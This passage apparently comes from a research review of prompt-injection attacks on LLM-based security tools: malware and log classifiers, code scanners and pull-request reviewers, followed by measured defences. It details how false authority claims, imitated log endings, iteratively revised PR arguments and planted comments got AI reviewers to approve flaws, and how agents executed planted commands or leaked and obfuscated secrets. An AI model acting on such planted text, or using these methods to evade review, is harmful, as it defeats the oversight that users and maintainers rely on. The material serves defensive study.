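The explanation also lowered the models' self-reported confidence when the verdict stayed the same. On files each model still called malicious, confidence fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 Pro (ten files) and 1.9 points for Claude (20 files). Drops of this size matter mainly for files close to a product's threshold for automatic action.

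Each model read each file once, and the researchers fixed the text in advance. An attacker who could resubmit a file and revise the explanation might mislead the models more often. A product might be misled less often than these models if, for instance, it warned its model not to trust a file's claims about itself. In a separate test, such a warning roughly halved Gemini's benign verdicts.

### A larger test with a smaller effect

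Hyeongjun Choi, the first author of that study, later ran a larger one alone, *MARS* (Choi, 2026), which tested six models on descriptions of 1,195 Windows and Linux files, half of them malicious. Without an attack, the models' accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 96.2%. But on the Windows files, a conventional classifier that used only the processor type, the file size and three similar facts did slightly better than the models' average, so their accuracy doesn't necessarily mean they understood what the programs did.

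Choi then altered the descriptions of 182 files and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2. Benign-looking material lowered their combined recall by only 4.4 points. Text that resembled instructions had no clear effect.

Several differences could explain why this result is much milder than 30 out of 35. The prompt in this study told the models to treat text from the file as untrusted. The models were different, and the benign-looking material may have explained the suspicious functions less well than the security-product story did. The study also counts "suspicious" as a successful detection, so a downgrade from malicious to suspicious doesn't lower its recall figures.

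In another version of the test, the model listed the program's behaviours and a fixed formula turned the list into a verdict. When the description contained instruction-like text, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 28 of the 44 malicious files it had previously caught this way, while GLM-5.2 missed none of 64. The averages don't show this serious failure, so a product maker who relied on them could easily choose the wrong model.

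All six models failed to return a verdict on eleven malicious files. The software that prepared the descriptions did not limit the length of a single string, so the descriptions of these files were between 2.9 and 25.2 megabytes. This was not a deliberate availability attack, but an attacker could cause the same failure by adding enough text to a file.

### False authority in a log entry

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini on synthetic log entries in May 2026. Each condition had 120 malicious entries, covering attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection, and 80 benign ones. The researchers added text to one attacker-written field of each malicious entry, then asked the model for a label, a summary or a recommended response.

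The table shows how often each attack succeeded without any defence.

| Planted text | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the log's structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Override disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pandey and Bhujang don't report a run without planted text, but the 0% figures for labels suggest that GPT-4o-mini rarely called a malicious entry benign by itself. So the false claims of authority probably caused most of the 82 wrong labels counted in the 68% figure.

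These claims can combine two classes of attack. In the paper's example, the attacker gives false context by claiming that the entry is already approved, then orders the model to label it benign. The order alone failed every time in the label test, so the claimed authority seems to have made the difference. Security teams do approve some unusual traffic in advance, and a single log entry doesn't show whether they have.

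*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reports higher rates. It used three commercial models and 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. Without defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. That average combines four attack goals, including creating false alarms and extracting information, so it doesn't measure how often an intruder can hide an attack.

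Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text across several log entries, and this succeeded 76.4% of the time. Limiting the length of each field may therefore not help much if the model reads many entries together, and a filter that checks one entry at a time may miss the planted text because each fragment looks harmless on its own.

### How a summary can fail without the word "benign"

In Pandey and Bhujang's test, text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict caused 96% of the summaries to leave out the attack, play it down or state that no action was necessary. The paper records no explicit benign label in any of these summaries.

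Suppose a log shows a visitor sending a database command through a login form 40 times, until the server returns customer records. A model could summarize the log by writing that one visitor made 40 requests to the login page and that the site stayed online. The summary would be accurate, but an analyst who read nothing else would not know that the visitor had stolen data.

The triage task itself makes it possible to mislead the model. Labelling an entry means choosing among a few words with the signs of the attack in view. Summarising it also means deciding which facts matter, and a fake final verdict makes it look as if someone has already decided. The fake system messages that SentinelLABS found in the Gaslight malware use a related trick.

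The count of zero benign labels may not be exact, because the one spoiled summary the paper prints contains the word "benign". Still, Pandey and Bhujang are right to warn that a check for that word would miss most of these failures. A better check would compare the summary with the log and test whether the summary mentions the attack.

An experiment from *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, also suggests that free text is easier to corrupt. Nakajima planted an override in data from a compromised computer. The override imitated the end of a data record and was written as if by an administrator. An AI investigator then had to report whether anything looked suspicious. The table shows how often the override hid the intrusion, with 50 trials per figure.

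| What the prompt asked for | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed JSON answer | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

Overrides can therefore still work against some models, at least when they also claim authority and imitate the data format. The fixed answer format was much safer than the casual request for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did equally well with both. But the JSON prompt also named signs to look for, and its sample answer said that the computer was suspicious, so a model that copied the sample would have passed. The low rates may therefore be partly due to the prompt's content as well as its format.

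Pandey and Bhujang's results also show that a label isn't always the safer output, since false authority corrupted more labels than summaries.

### From a recommendation to an action

In the same log study, planted text led GPT-4o-mini to recommend no action, or to discourage escalation, on up to 39% of malicious entries. This is less than half the worst rate for summaries, but the harm is more direct because the model advises the analyst not to act. An analyst who gets a vague summary may still investigate.

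A model that can also carry out its recommendations gives an attacker more options. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and fix faults. Any user whose input causes an error may be able to put text in these logs, because error messages often repeat the input. Shah planted commands in the logs and counted how often the first dangerous command a model tried to run exactly matched a planted one. The test software intercepted all the dangerous commands.

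In April 2026, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the models were prompted only to investigate and report, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and no other model's rate exceeded 1.9%. Some of Llama's failures had little to do with deception, since it also tried to run dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs.

Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never copied a planted command, tried dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attack trials, compared with none of the trials with harmless logs. GPT-4o resisted one crude override in all five attempts but followed a command disguised as a standard repair procedure in all five. The malware test showed a similar contrast, although these two examples are much weaker evidence.

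Agents that analyse program files can have the same problem. Santos-Grueiro planted text in 20 harmless test programs and gave them to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models proposed the unsafe action that the text called for in 35 of 40 cases, and never did so with the unaltered programs. In a later test on 16 other programs, the text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the action. These results differ too much to combine into a single success rate for "malware agents".

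### Evidence that text can't change

An attacker who adds an explanation to a malicious program still needs the program to work. The text that Choi and colleagues added never runs, so it should not affect a program's behaviour, though they did not run the altered files to confirm this. As a side effect, the additions hid some files from Windows Defender. It had detected 39 of the 50 original files but missed ten of those after the change, presumably because the added text disturbed the patterns it looks for.

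Because the program has to work, the defender can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. If the record shows that the program copied saved passwords and sent them to an unknown server, text in the file can't remove that event. Choi and colleagues did not design their attack to defeat a sandbox, and their results apply only to products that read a file without running it.

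Sandbox evidence can be incomplete too. Choi's *MARS* experiments recorded each program for 60 seconds, and a program may do nothing harmful in that time. Malware can also check for analysis tools, as the Ukrainian attackers' programs did, and stay inactive if it finds them.

The model also has to use the evidence well. Choi added sandbox records for 20 files and again had Gemini 2.5 Flash list behaviours for a formula to score. Detection rose from five to seven of the seven malicious Windows files, but fell from six to five of the seven malicious Linux files. With so few files, the results show only that more evidence doesn't automatically produce a better verdict. A false story might also explain away some of the recorded behaviour, since real security products also watch other programs and contact remote servers.

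The sandbox's record can also contain the attacker's words. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a monitoring tool that records a program sending a message over the network. The tool's record that the program sent the message can be trustworthy even though the attacker wrote the message's contents. A product needs to keep the record of the event separate from those contents, or planted text can also reach the model through the sandbox.

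Using several tools doesn't solve this if they all read the same text. Santos-Grueiro planted evidence of a false capability in 16 programs and examined them with three common analysis tools. Two models wrote reports combining the results, and a simple rule accepted a claim if enough records supported it. The rule accepted the false claim in all 32 reports, compared with six of 32 for the unaltered programs. In a test on eight of the programs, it never accepted the claim when the models saw only one tool's results at a time. The three tools' results were not independent, because they repeated evidence from the same place in the file or from a common source.

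## What misleads automated code security scanners?

A code scanner mostly reads the work of honest programmers, looking for mistakes that an intruder could use, such as a login form that passes a visitor's text straight to the database. But an attacker who can add code to the project may try to get a flaw past the scanner. This attacker might be a dishonest employee, someone who writes a library the project relies on, or a stranger contributing to an open-source project. Strangers contribute through pull requests, which are proposed changes with a title and description written by the contributor.

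### What the products do

A rule-based scanner checks code against fixed rules, such as one that flags every database command assembled from pieces of text. It gives the same result each time, and ordinary comments in the code don't affect it. But general rules don't cover requirements specific to one shop, such as letting customers cancel only their own orders. An LLM can infer such a requirement from names, comments and documentation, and may notice a page that doesn't check whose order is being cancelled.

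Anthropic launched its scanner as Claude Code Security in February 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026) and now calls it Claude Security. On its product page, Anthropic argues that pattern-matching tools can raise many false alarms and miss complex flaws, whereas Claude can read a project's history and trace data across files. The hosted service is in public beta for enterprise customers and uses Claude Mythos models. A separate plugin runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, using any model the user's account allows.

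By default, a full scan with the plugin starts with a group of agents mapping the project's structure. Other agents look for flaws, and a third group independently checks each finding. For each finding that passes, the report gives its severity, a confidence level and how an attacker could exploit it. If the user asks for a fix, one agent drafts it in a scratch copy and another reviews it, running the project's tests where possible. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can find different flaws.

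Such tools do find real problems. Anthropic reports that its earlier pull-request reviewer caught a flaw in an internal tool that would have let an outsider run code, and staff fixed it before merging the change.

Rivals include OpenAI's Aardvark, which TechInformed dates to late 2025, and CodeRabbit, which reviews pull requests. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) calls CodeRabbit the most popular code review app on GitHub.

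Anthropic's plugin can check pull requests automatically and block them, but in its documentation Anthropic tells customers to use this feature only where they trust everyone who can add code. A person with that access could influence the scan, get the scanner to run their own code, and use up model requests that the customer pays for. By default, the check fails for any pull request from a fork, the separate copy of a project that outside contributors usually work in. An open-source project therefore can't rely on this feature, as supplied, to screen changes from strangers.

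Trusting the staff isn't enough either, because a full scan also covers what Anthropic calls "code you didn't write". A copied library includes its authors' comments and documentation.

### What the scanner reads

| Material | Who can write it | How it might hide a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Contributors, authors of copied libraries | The flaw depends on several files, or sits in a very large one |
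| Comments | The same people | A claim that another part of the system checks the input |
| Names | The same people | A function with "validate" in its name that validates nothing |
| Documentation | The same people | A statement that only trusted staff can reach a page |
| Pull request title, description and commit messages | The contributor | An argument that the change is safe or urgent |
| Reports from other tools | The tool, working from files the contributor may have written | A false report that a safety check exists |
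| Retrieved examples | Anyone who can add to the collection | A flawed function stored as a safe one |
| The product's notes about the project | The customer, often with the model's help | A wrong assumption that later scans inherit |

The computer ignores comments, and a function works the same under a different name, so an attacker can change either without breaking the program.

A scanner can't simply ignore a project's documentation, because true statements about trusted users and intended behaviour make it more accurate. For example, a function that deletes accounts may be harmless on a page that only administrators can reach, but it is a serious vulnerability if the documentation is wrong and other users can reach the page. Anthropic says its scan takes such statements into account and warns that a wrong one can hide a vulnerability.

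### Fixed comments had little effect

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested whether false comments hide flaws. Thornton wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known flaw. Eight models reviewed the programs both without comments and with misleading ones. The misleading comments cited invented records, or claimed that a security team had approved the code or that another system already checked the input. The printed example also includes an instruction not to report the flaw, so it combines false context with an instruction override.

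The last two columns count the programs for which the comments changed the result.

| Model | Caught, bare code | Caught, false comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
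| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

If the comments had no overall effect, each changed result would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For DeepSeek Chat, six results changed and five went the same way. Six coin tosses give a split at least that uneven with probability

*p* = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22

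so the result could easily be chance. No model had a lower *p*, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have gone undetected. Thornton calculates that even a model that newly missed five programs and newly caught none would have a *p* of 0.063, which is above the significance threshold.

The scoring may also hide some successful attacks. A reply counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so a model that repeated a comment about "no injection risk" could get credit for finding the injection. Bare code has no comment to repeat, so this error can't cancel out between the two versions, although Thornton argues that scoring errors do because the same rule applies to both. One of 14 checked replies to more elaborate comments had this problem.

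Thornton also wrote all the comments in advance. Llama missed 12 of the 72 flaws it had previously caught and caught 11 it had previously missed. Each model read each version once, so it is unclear how many of those results would have changed on a second reading of the same version. An attacker only needs a comment that works on the flaw in question, even if it doesn't work on average.

Models missed some flaws even without misleading comments. Four of the five commercial models, for example, missed a flaw in which the time a program takes to check a login reveals part of a secret. An attacker who can choose the flaw could pick one like this and would not need to add misleading comments.

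### Notices to AI in real scripts

In March 2026 Cloudflare found people using code comments to try to mislead its detection systems. Some users were running proxy scripts on Workers, Cloudflare's platform for running customers' small programs. One script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI tools, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a follow-up test of seven unnamed models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. 20 or fewer comments reduced one of the cheaper models' detection rate from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, most models treated the repetition as suspicious, and another cheap model flagged 91% of the scripts. Some leading models returned garbled text or refusals at that volume, so enough comments can also work as an availability attack.

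According to Cloudflare, misleading comments reduced detection most when they made up less than 1% of a file. Average detection was then 53.3%, compared with 67.3% without comments. File size may explain this drop, because the same number of comments is a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files. With or without added comments, they caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes. Burying a few malicious lines in a large, legitimate library seems to evade detection better than adding comments that misdescribe them.

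### A well-argued pull request

A contributor can also put the false story in the pull request. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) measures the story's effect by keeping a flawed change the same and varying only the accompanying story. The comparison separates the effect of a persuasive story from the difficulty of spotting the flaw.

In a study first published in March 2026, Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the AI code reviewers of 20 real projects, some of which used Claude Code and the others CodeRabbit. They took 33 known vulnerabilities from these projects, reintroduced each one by reverting its original fix, and submitted the change to the project's reviewer in a private copy of the project.

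The reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes when the description was neutral. Three of the other four passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit, which the researchers reported to the company.

Blunt claims almost never got a rejected change approved. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried every combination of three templates, which claimed authority, asserted that the code was correct or misstated its purpose. These succeeded once in 264 tests, and the reviewer rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Such claims could also backfire. Claude Code approved one change with a neutral description but rejected it when the description claimed to add a protection that the code removed. In another case, it wrote that security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in comments.

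An LLM then wrote a description that argued from the code that the change was necessary and safe. After each rejection, it revised the description to answer the reviewer's objections. This got 32 of the 33 changes approved, for less than $2 per attempt. Excluding the four that needed no argument, 28 of 29 were approved (still 97%).

One successful description contained a mathematical "proof" about a change to Strapi, a system for managing website content. According to the proof, the change couldn't expose anything new because adding a search condition can only reduce the number of records a user gets back. The reviewer called the change provably secure and rated its security ten out of ten. But the flaw exposed private fields, and the proof covered only the number of records.

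The approvals were fairly stable. In repeated reviews, Claude Code approved the same changes 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The one change that never passed contained a command that runs text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged that command every time, whatever the description said.

### Labels and reports from other tools

CodeRabbit searches the code to check suspected problems, and its reviews show which searches it ran. In one case, the attacking LLM put the text CodeRabbit was searching for into a comment. The search matched the comment, and CodeRabbit concluded that a safety measure was present, although the program itself hadn't changed.

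Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how models respond to false assurances and false alarms. They built a program that analyses C and C++ functions and writes notes about their safety checks. They gave models these notes with 916 pairs of functions, each pair containing one flawed and one repaired function. They falsified some of the notes, either listing the missing check in a flawed function as present or listing the new check in a repaired function as missing.

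False assurances that a check was present lowered detection by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a later test. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. A model told that a check is missing tends to look for it and find it, while a model told that the check is present has less reason to look. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, so in this experiment a tool's reports could do the scanner much more harm than good.

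In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models by keeping the code the same and changing who had supposedly written it, how the prompt described the task, or what an earlier analysis had concluded. For example, they attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The gap between a model's verdicts with a reassuring cue and with an alarming one averaged 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier conclusion and 18.4% for the code's author.

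These gaps include the effect of the alarming cue, so they don't show how much an attacker could gain over a neutral prompt. The task description had the largest effect, but the defender normally writes it. In a separate demonstration, Shahriar and colleagues forged only material that an attacker might supply: information about the change and a report of an earlier scan. The forged material caused a model to miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected.

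Cues like these mainly change how readily a model flags code, and don't help it find the actual flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw the same problem in a preliminary experiment on 497 files. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the flawed files but also 96.8% of the repaired ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. When the prompt asserted that the flaw was absent, it flagged only 3.6% of the flawed files. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell less, from 95.7% to 88.8%, but 46% of its correct verdicts came with an explanation that described a different issue.

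### Adaptation, model or task?

Thornton found almost no effect, while Alexopoulos and colleagues got nearly everything through. Two later studies also disagree. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in a second paper named *ALIBI*, report that adaptive false comments defeated four research detectors in over 90% of cases. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tried refined descriptions and comments on newer models in October, and both usually failed.

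| Test | What the attacker changed | Revised after feedback | Reviewer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Comments | No | Eight models | No significant effect |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Description, commit message, comments | No | Claude Code, CodeRabbit | None of 29 that lasted |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | The same | Yes | The same | 28 of 29 |
| Gong and colleagues | Title and description | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5; GPT-5.5 | 13 of 159; 2 of 159 |
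| Gong and colleagues | Comments | Yes | The same | 2 of 159; 2 of 159 |
| Gong and colleagues | The code itself | Yes | The same | 33 of 159; 25 of 159 |

Adaptation is the best explanation for the difference between the first study and the second. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the blunt claims and the refined arguments on the same flaws and reviewers, and only the refined arguments worked. They also checked that the attacker wasn't just benefiting from more attempts, by generating ten fresh descriptions, without feedback, for each of the 17 flaws that had passed only after revision. At least one description passed for seven of the flaws, but none of those approvals held in all five repeat reviews.

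Even before it was revised using feedback, the description that argued about the actual code won approval for 15 of the 33 changes. A few of those would have passed anyway, but the argument was clearly more persuasive than a claim of authority.

The choice of model is unlikely to explain why those two studies disagree. The best-known model Thornton tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and the Claude Code reviewers used models from the preceding Claude 4.5 series.

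The model may matter more in the October results. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the Claude 4.5 models, and much stronger than the small or older models behind Wu and Nita-Rotaru's four detectors. But Gong and colleagues also let the reviewers run the code and told them to inspect every part of a change for themselves, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues had not let Claude Code run code. A persuasive false argument is much less effective if the reviewer can test it. No experiment has varied the model and the permission to run code separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

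The lower success rates don't come from giving the attacker too few attempts. Gong and colleagues allowed five, and every successful attack on Claude Code in the earlier study needed at most four revisions.

The task probably matters too. Thornton's short programs contained everything a model needed to check a false comment against the code. A pull request, however, changes a few lines of a large project, and its description can cite protections elsewhere. Shahriar and colleagues found that detection of flaws that require understanding what the code means was 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to misleading cues as detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern. Thornton's models also only had to mention the flaw, while a pull-request reviewer has to decide whether it is serious enough to block the change.

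Gong and colleagues' most successful attacker changed the code as well as the words. In one example, a file server had a faulty check on which folder a visitor could read. The reviewer explained the fault, and the attacker fixed it but left another route to files outside the folder. The reviewer confirmed that the reported problem was gone and approved the change. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and they could show that an exploit still worked on it.

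An attacker who could revise only the code got 33 of 159 flaws past Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 approved about ten of these in the first round, with a neutral description and before the attacker had received any feedback. Of the remaining 149 flaws, about 23 (15%) got through because the attacker revised the code. An attacker who could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer got 70 of the 159 flaws (44%) through.

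The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker. When the attacker learned only whether the change had passed, the code attack succeeded 19 times. Adding the location of the problem raised this to 25, and adding the explanation raised it to 33. Honest programmers need the same information to fix their mistakes, so withholding it would make a product less useful.

### When the scanner holds keys

A scanner that misses a flaw leaves it in the code. If the scanner can also open files, run commands and post messages, it can do other kinds of damage. Many scanners run inside a build system, which automatically tests and packages a project whenever somebody changes it. These systems often hold passwords and keys, such as those for publishing a new version.

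In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw of this kind in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which connects Claude Code to a project's build system. Many projects use it for code review. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and removed secrets from its environment, but it had not done the same for the tool that reads files.

In a laboratory test, Microsoft gave the model text of the kind an outsider can post in a comment or pull request. The text presented its request as a compliance review. The model then used the file-reading tool to find the project's Anthropic key, and altered the key slightly before printing it. The change hid the key from GitHub's automatic search for leaked keys, but an attacker could easily have reversed it. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking access to the files involved.

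SecurityWeek reports that researchers used the title of a pull request to make Claude Code Security Review, an automated reviewer, run commands and then publish credentials as one of its security findings. The leak required a single process that read text from an outsider, had access to a secret and could send the secret out. A scanner that only reads code and returns a verdict has no access to secrets and no way to send them out, so the same text could at worst change its verdict.

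An AI tool that can write code can also be tricked into writing malicious code. Microsoft started its research after seeing real prompt injection attempts in public projects. In one, someone asked an AI bot for a diagnostic feature that looked harmless. The bot, which could search the project, read files and propose changes, proposed adding hidden code to a documentation page. If anyone had merged the change, the code would have stolen visitors' login tokens. The project was a copy of a larger one, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was using it for practice. Planted text could similarly alter the repairs a scanner proposes, and developers may be less suspicious of a change that comes from a security tool.

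An attacker can also suppress findings across multiple scans. Claude Security can draft a threat model that later scans can use. This file describes who might attack the project and which users the project trusts. Claude may consult the customer's other documents and connected services while drafting it. Anthropic warns that this material can mislead Claude, and asks customers to check the draft because a wrong statement could hide a vulnerability from a later scan.

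The company that runs a scanner may hold permissions for all its customers. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers used a simple pull request to run their own code on CodeRabbit's servers. From there they obtained the company's secrets and read and write access to a million code repositories, including private ones.

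## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Limiting a product's permissions contains the damage from a successful attack, but it doesn't correct a wrong verdict. To protect the verdict, a product maker can warn the model, mark the attacker's text, remove doubtful claims before the model reads them, check those claims against outside evidence, or consult several models. Researchers have tried all of these except the outside checks, which they have mostly just recommended.

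### Warning the model

The easiest defence to add is a few sentences in the prompt warning that the material may contain tricks. Orenstein and Birman gave their bot detectors three versions: a plain warning, a warning with examples of rewritten tweets and injections, and a warning that lists telltale features, such as repetitive phrasing or direct commands. The table shows average accuracy under attack. The rewriting columns cover only zero-shot rewrites.

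| Warning | Llama-3-8B, rewriting | Llama-3-8B, injection | Gemma-7B, rewriting | Gemma-7B, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.488 | 0.638 | 0.466 |
| Plain | 0.793 | 0.389 | 0.631 | 0.249 |
| With examples | 0.843 | 0.251 | 0.581 | 0.236 |
| With features | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.562 | 0.549 |

The list of features protected Llama against most of the injections. With the list, Llama caught 72% of the bots on average, compared with 15% without a warning. But Gemma, given the same list, caught three of the 1,000 bots under the instruction override.

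On rewritten tweets, the plain warning raised Llama's recall from 77% to 95%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 15% to 36%. The model had simply become more likely to flag anyone, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

Some of the injection results look like mistakes. On a balanced set, an accuracy of 0.25 is much worse than random guessing. With the plain warning and the safety injection, Gemma flagged 99% of the genuine accounts and 3% of the bots, so reversing its answers would have made an excellent detector. Llama's false positive rate with the same warning was 34% in two of the injection tests and 99% in the third, although the genuine accounts should have been the same each time. An error in scoring or reading the replies seems likely, so these figures are poor evidence that warnings do harm.

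Choi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro malware containing a false explanation, with and without a warning that the attacker controls a file's strings and metadata and that a file's claims about itself need verification. With the warning, benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 files (82.9%) to 15 (42.9%), and downgrades of any kind fell from 31 to 22. Fourteen files were no longer judged benign once the warning was added, and no file changed in the other direction, so the drop in benign verdicts is very unlikely to be due to chance.

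A warning doesn't give the model the facts it needs for verification, which may be why 15 files still got through. All 35 files were malware, so the test doesn't show whether the warned model would start rejecting real security software.

### Marking the text and restricting the answer

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini on log entries in three defended settings and an undefended one. All three defended settings wrapped each log field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. One setting added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. Another instead forced the output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

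The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The average covers four attacks on three tasks. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, averages only the most successful attack on each task.

| Setting | Average | False authority, labels | Imitated log structure, summaries | Best attack on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 68% |
| Tags and warning | 17.3% | 15% | 75% | 43% |
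| Tags, warning, phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 27% | 26% |
| Tags, warning, fixed output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 30% |

The phrase filter and the fixed output do about equally well against the wording that works best for the task, which is what an attacker would choose. Roughly a quarter to a third of those attacks still succeed. The fixed output looks strongest on average, but that average includes attacks that hardly ever worked, such as the override disguised as encoded text. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the two defences together.

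Fixed output doesn't stop the model from returning "benign". False authority corrupted more labels with the fixed output (33%) than with the tags and warning alone (15%).

Some classifiers can't write free text. Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI, returns only a probability for each answer the developer has defined. Li and colleagues found that forged data fields got no harmful requests past Jev, but got 19% to 29% of previously caught phishing emails through. Llama Guard 3, a small model trained only to label unsafe content, did worse. Adding one sentence that described an email as a training example made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged.

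### Taking the claims away

Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared four defences against false comments in code. The mildest tells the detector to trust only what it can verify in the code. A stricter version also tells it to judge the code alone first, and to change that judgment only if it finds a mistake. The third runs the code-only analysis as a separate call, on a copy without comments, and gives the detector the result. In the fourth, another LLM deletes every comment that it can't confirm from the visible code.

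The test covered four research detectors. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini and looks up similar past flaws, while VulTrial runs a debate among GPT-4o agents. The table shows the share of previously detected flaws that the detector missed after the attacker had revised the comments for up to five rounds.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
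|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Warning | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Warning, code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

Warnings helped only Vul-RAG. The other detectors often cited the warning and then accepted the comment anyway.

The separate analysis protected VulnLLM-R completely but did almost nothing for VulTrial, whose agents are designed to challenge earlier conclusions and so returned to the false comment's claim. An isolated analysis is useful only if later steps can't easily overturn it. VulnLLM-R's perfect score of 0% doesn't rule out a downside, because a detector that ignored every comment, true or false, would get the same score.

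Deleting the comments did best, with success rates between 0.4% and 2.8%. These rates appear to count individual comments, though, and the attacker had ten styles of comment for each flaw. If each comment had an independent 2.5% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten would succeed is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

The ten comments make similar claims, so they probably aren't independent and the real figure may be lower. But the attacker had no chance to test them against the filter and revise them, and the filter is itself an LLM reading the attacker's text.

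The filter would also delete many honest comments, because programmers often use comments to explain what the visible code doesn't show. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject the simpler option of removing all comments because earlier research found that comments help detectors.

### Checking claims against outside evidence

A malware author can type a security company's name into a file, but can't produce that company's digital signature without its private key. Choi and colleagues therefore propose, but did not test, having ordinary software check the signature. The software would tell the model whether the claimed publisher is verified, unverified or contradicted, and would keep this result separate from the file's own claims.

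For phishing emails, Litvak recommends looking up the domain's age, checking lists of known threats and opening links in a sandbox. He concluded this after trying his prompts on ten especially difficult emails whose sender and link domains matched. Even the best combination of prompt and model let most of them through. He didn't test the lookups.

Support for these checks is therefore mostly indirect. The website study by Allagan and colleagues showed that evidence from such checks protects a product only if the verdict depends on it. Adding sandbox records gave mixed results in Choi's small malware test. If a product passes the evidence to an LLM and lets the LLM decide, the LLM is still a weak point.

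### InjectDefuser

InjectDefuser, the website defence from Koide and colleagues, combines several of these ideas in three layers.

The prompt layer puts the page between markers that contain a random identifier, so the attacker can't forge the closing marker in advance. It also splits the address into parts and tells the model to ignore any instructions or excuses on the page. The retrieval layer looks for a brand name in the page's title and description, then adds that brand's real domains to the prompt. The output layer checks that the reply has the required fields and types. It repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

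| Measure | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, built pages, plain prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 84.7% |
| Attack success, built pages, InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 36.7% | 61.7% |
| Attack success, real sites, plain prompt | 52.0% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 77.8% |
| Attack success, real sites, InjectDefuser | 8.9% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 48.0% |
| False positives, plain prompt | 1.6% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
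| False positives, InjectDefuser | 1.2% | 4.4% | 25.2% | 3.6% |

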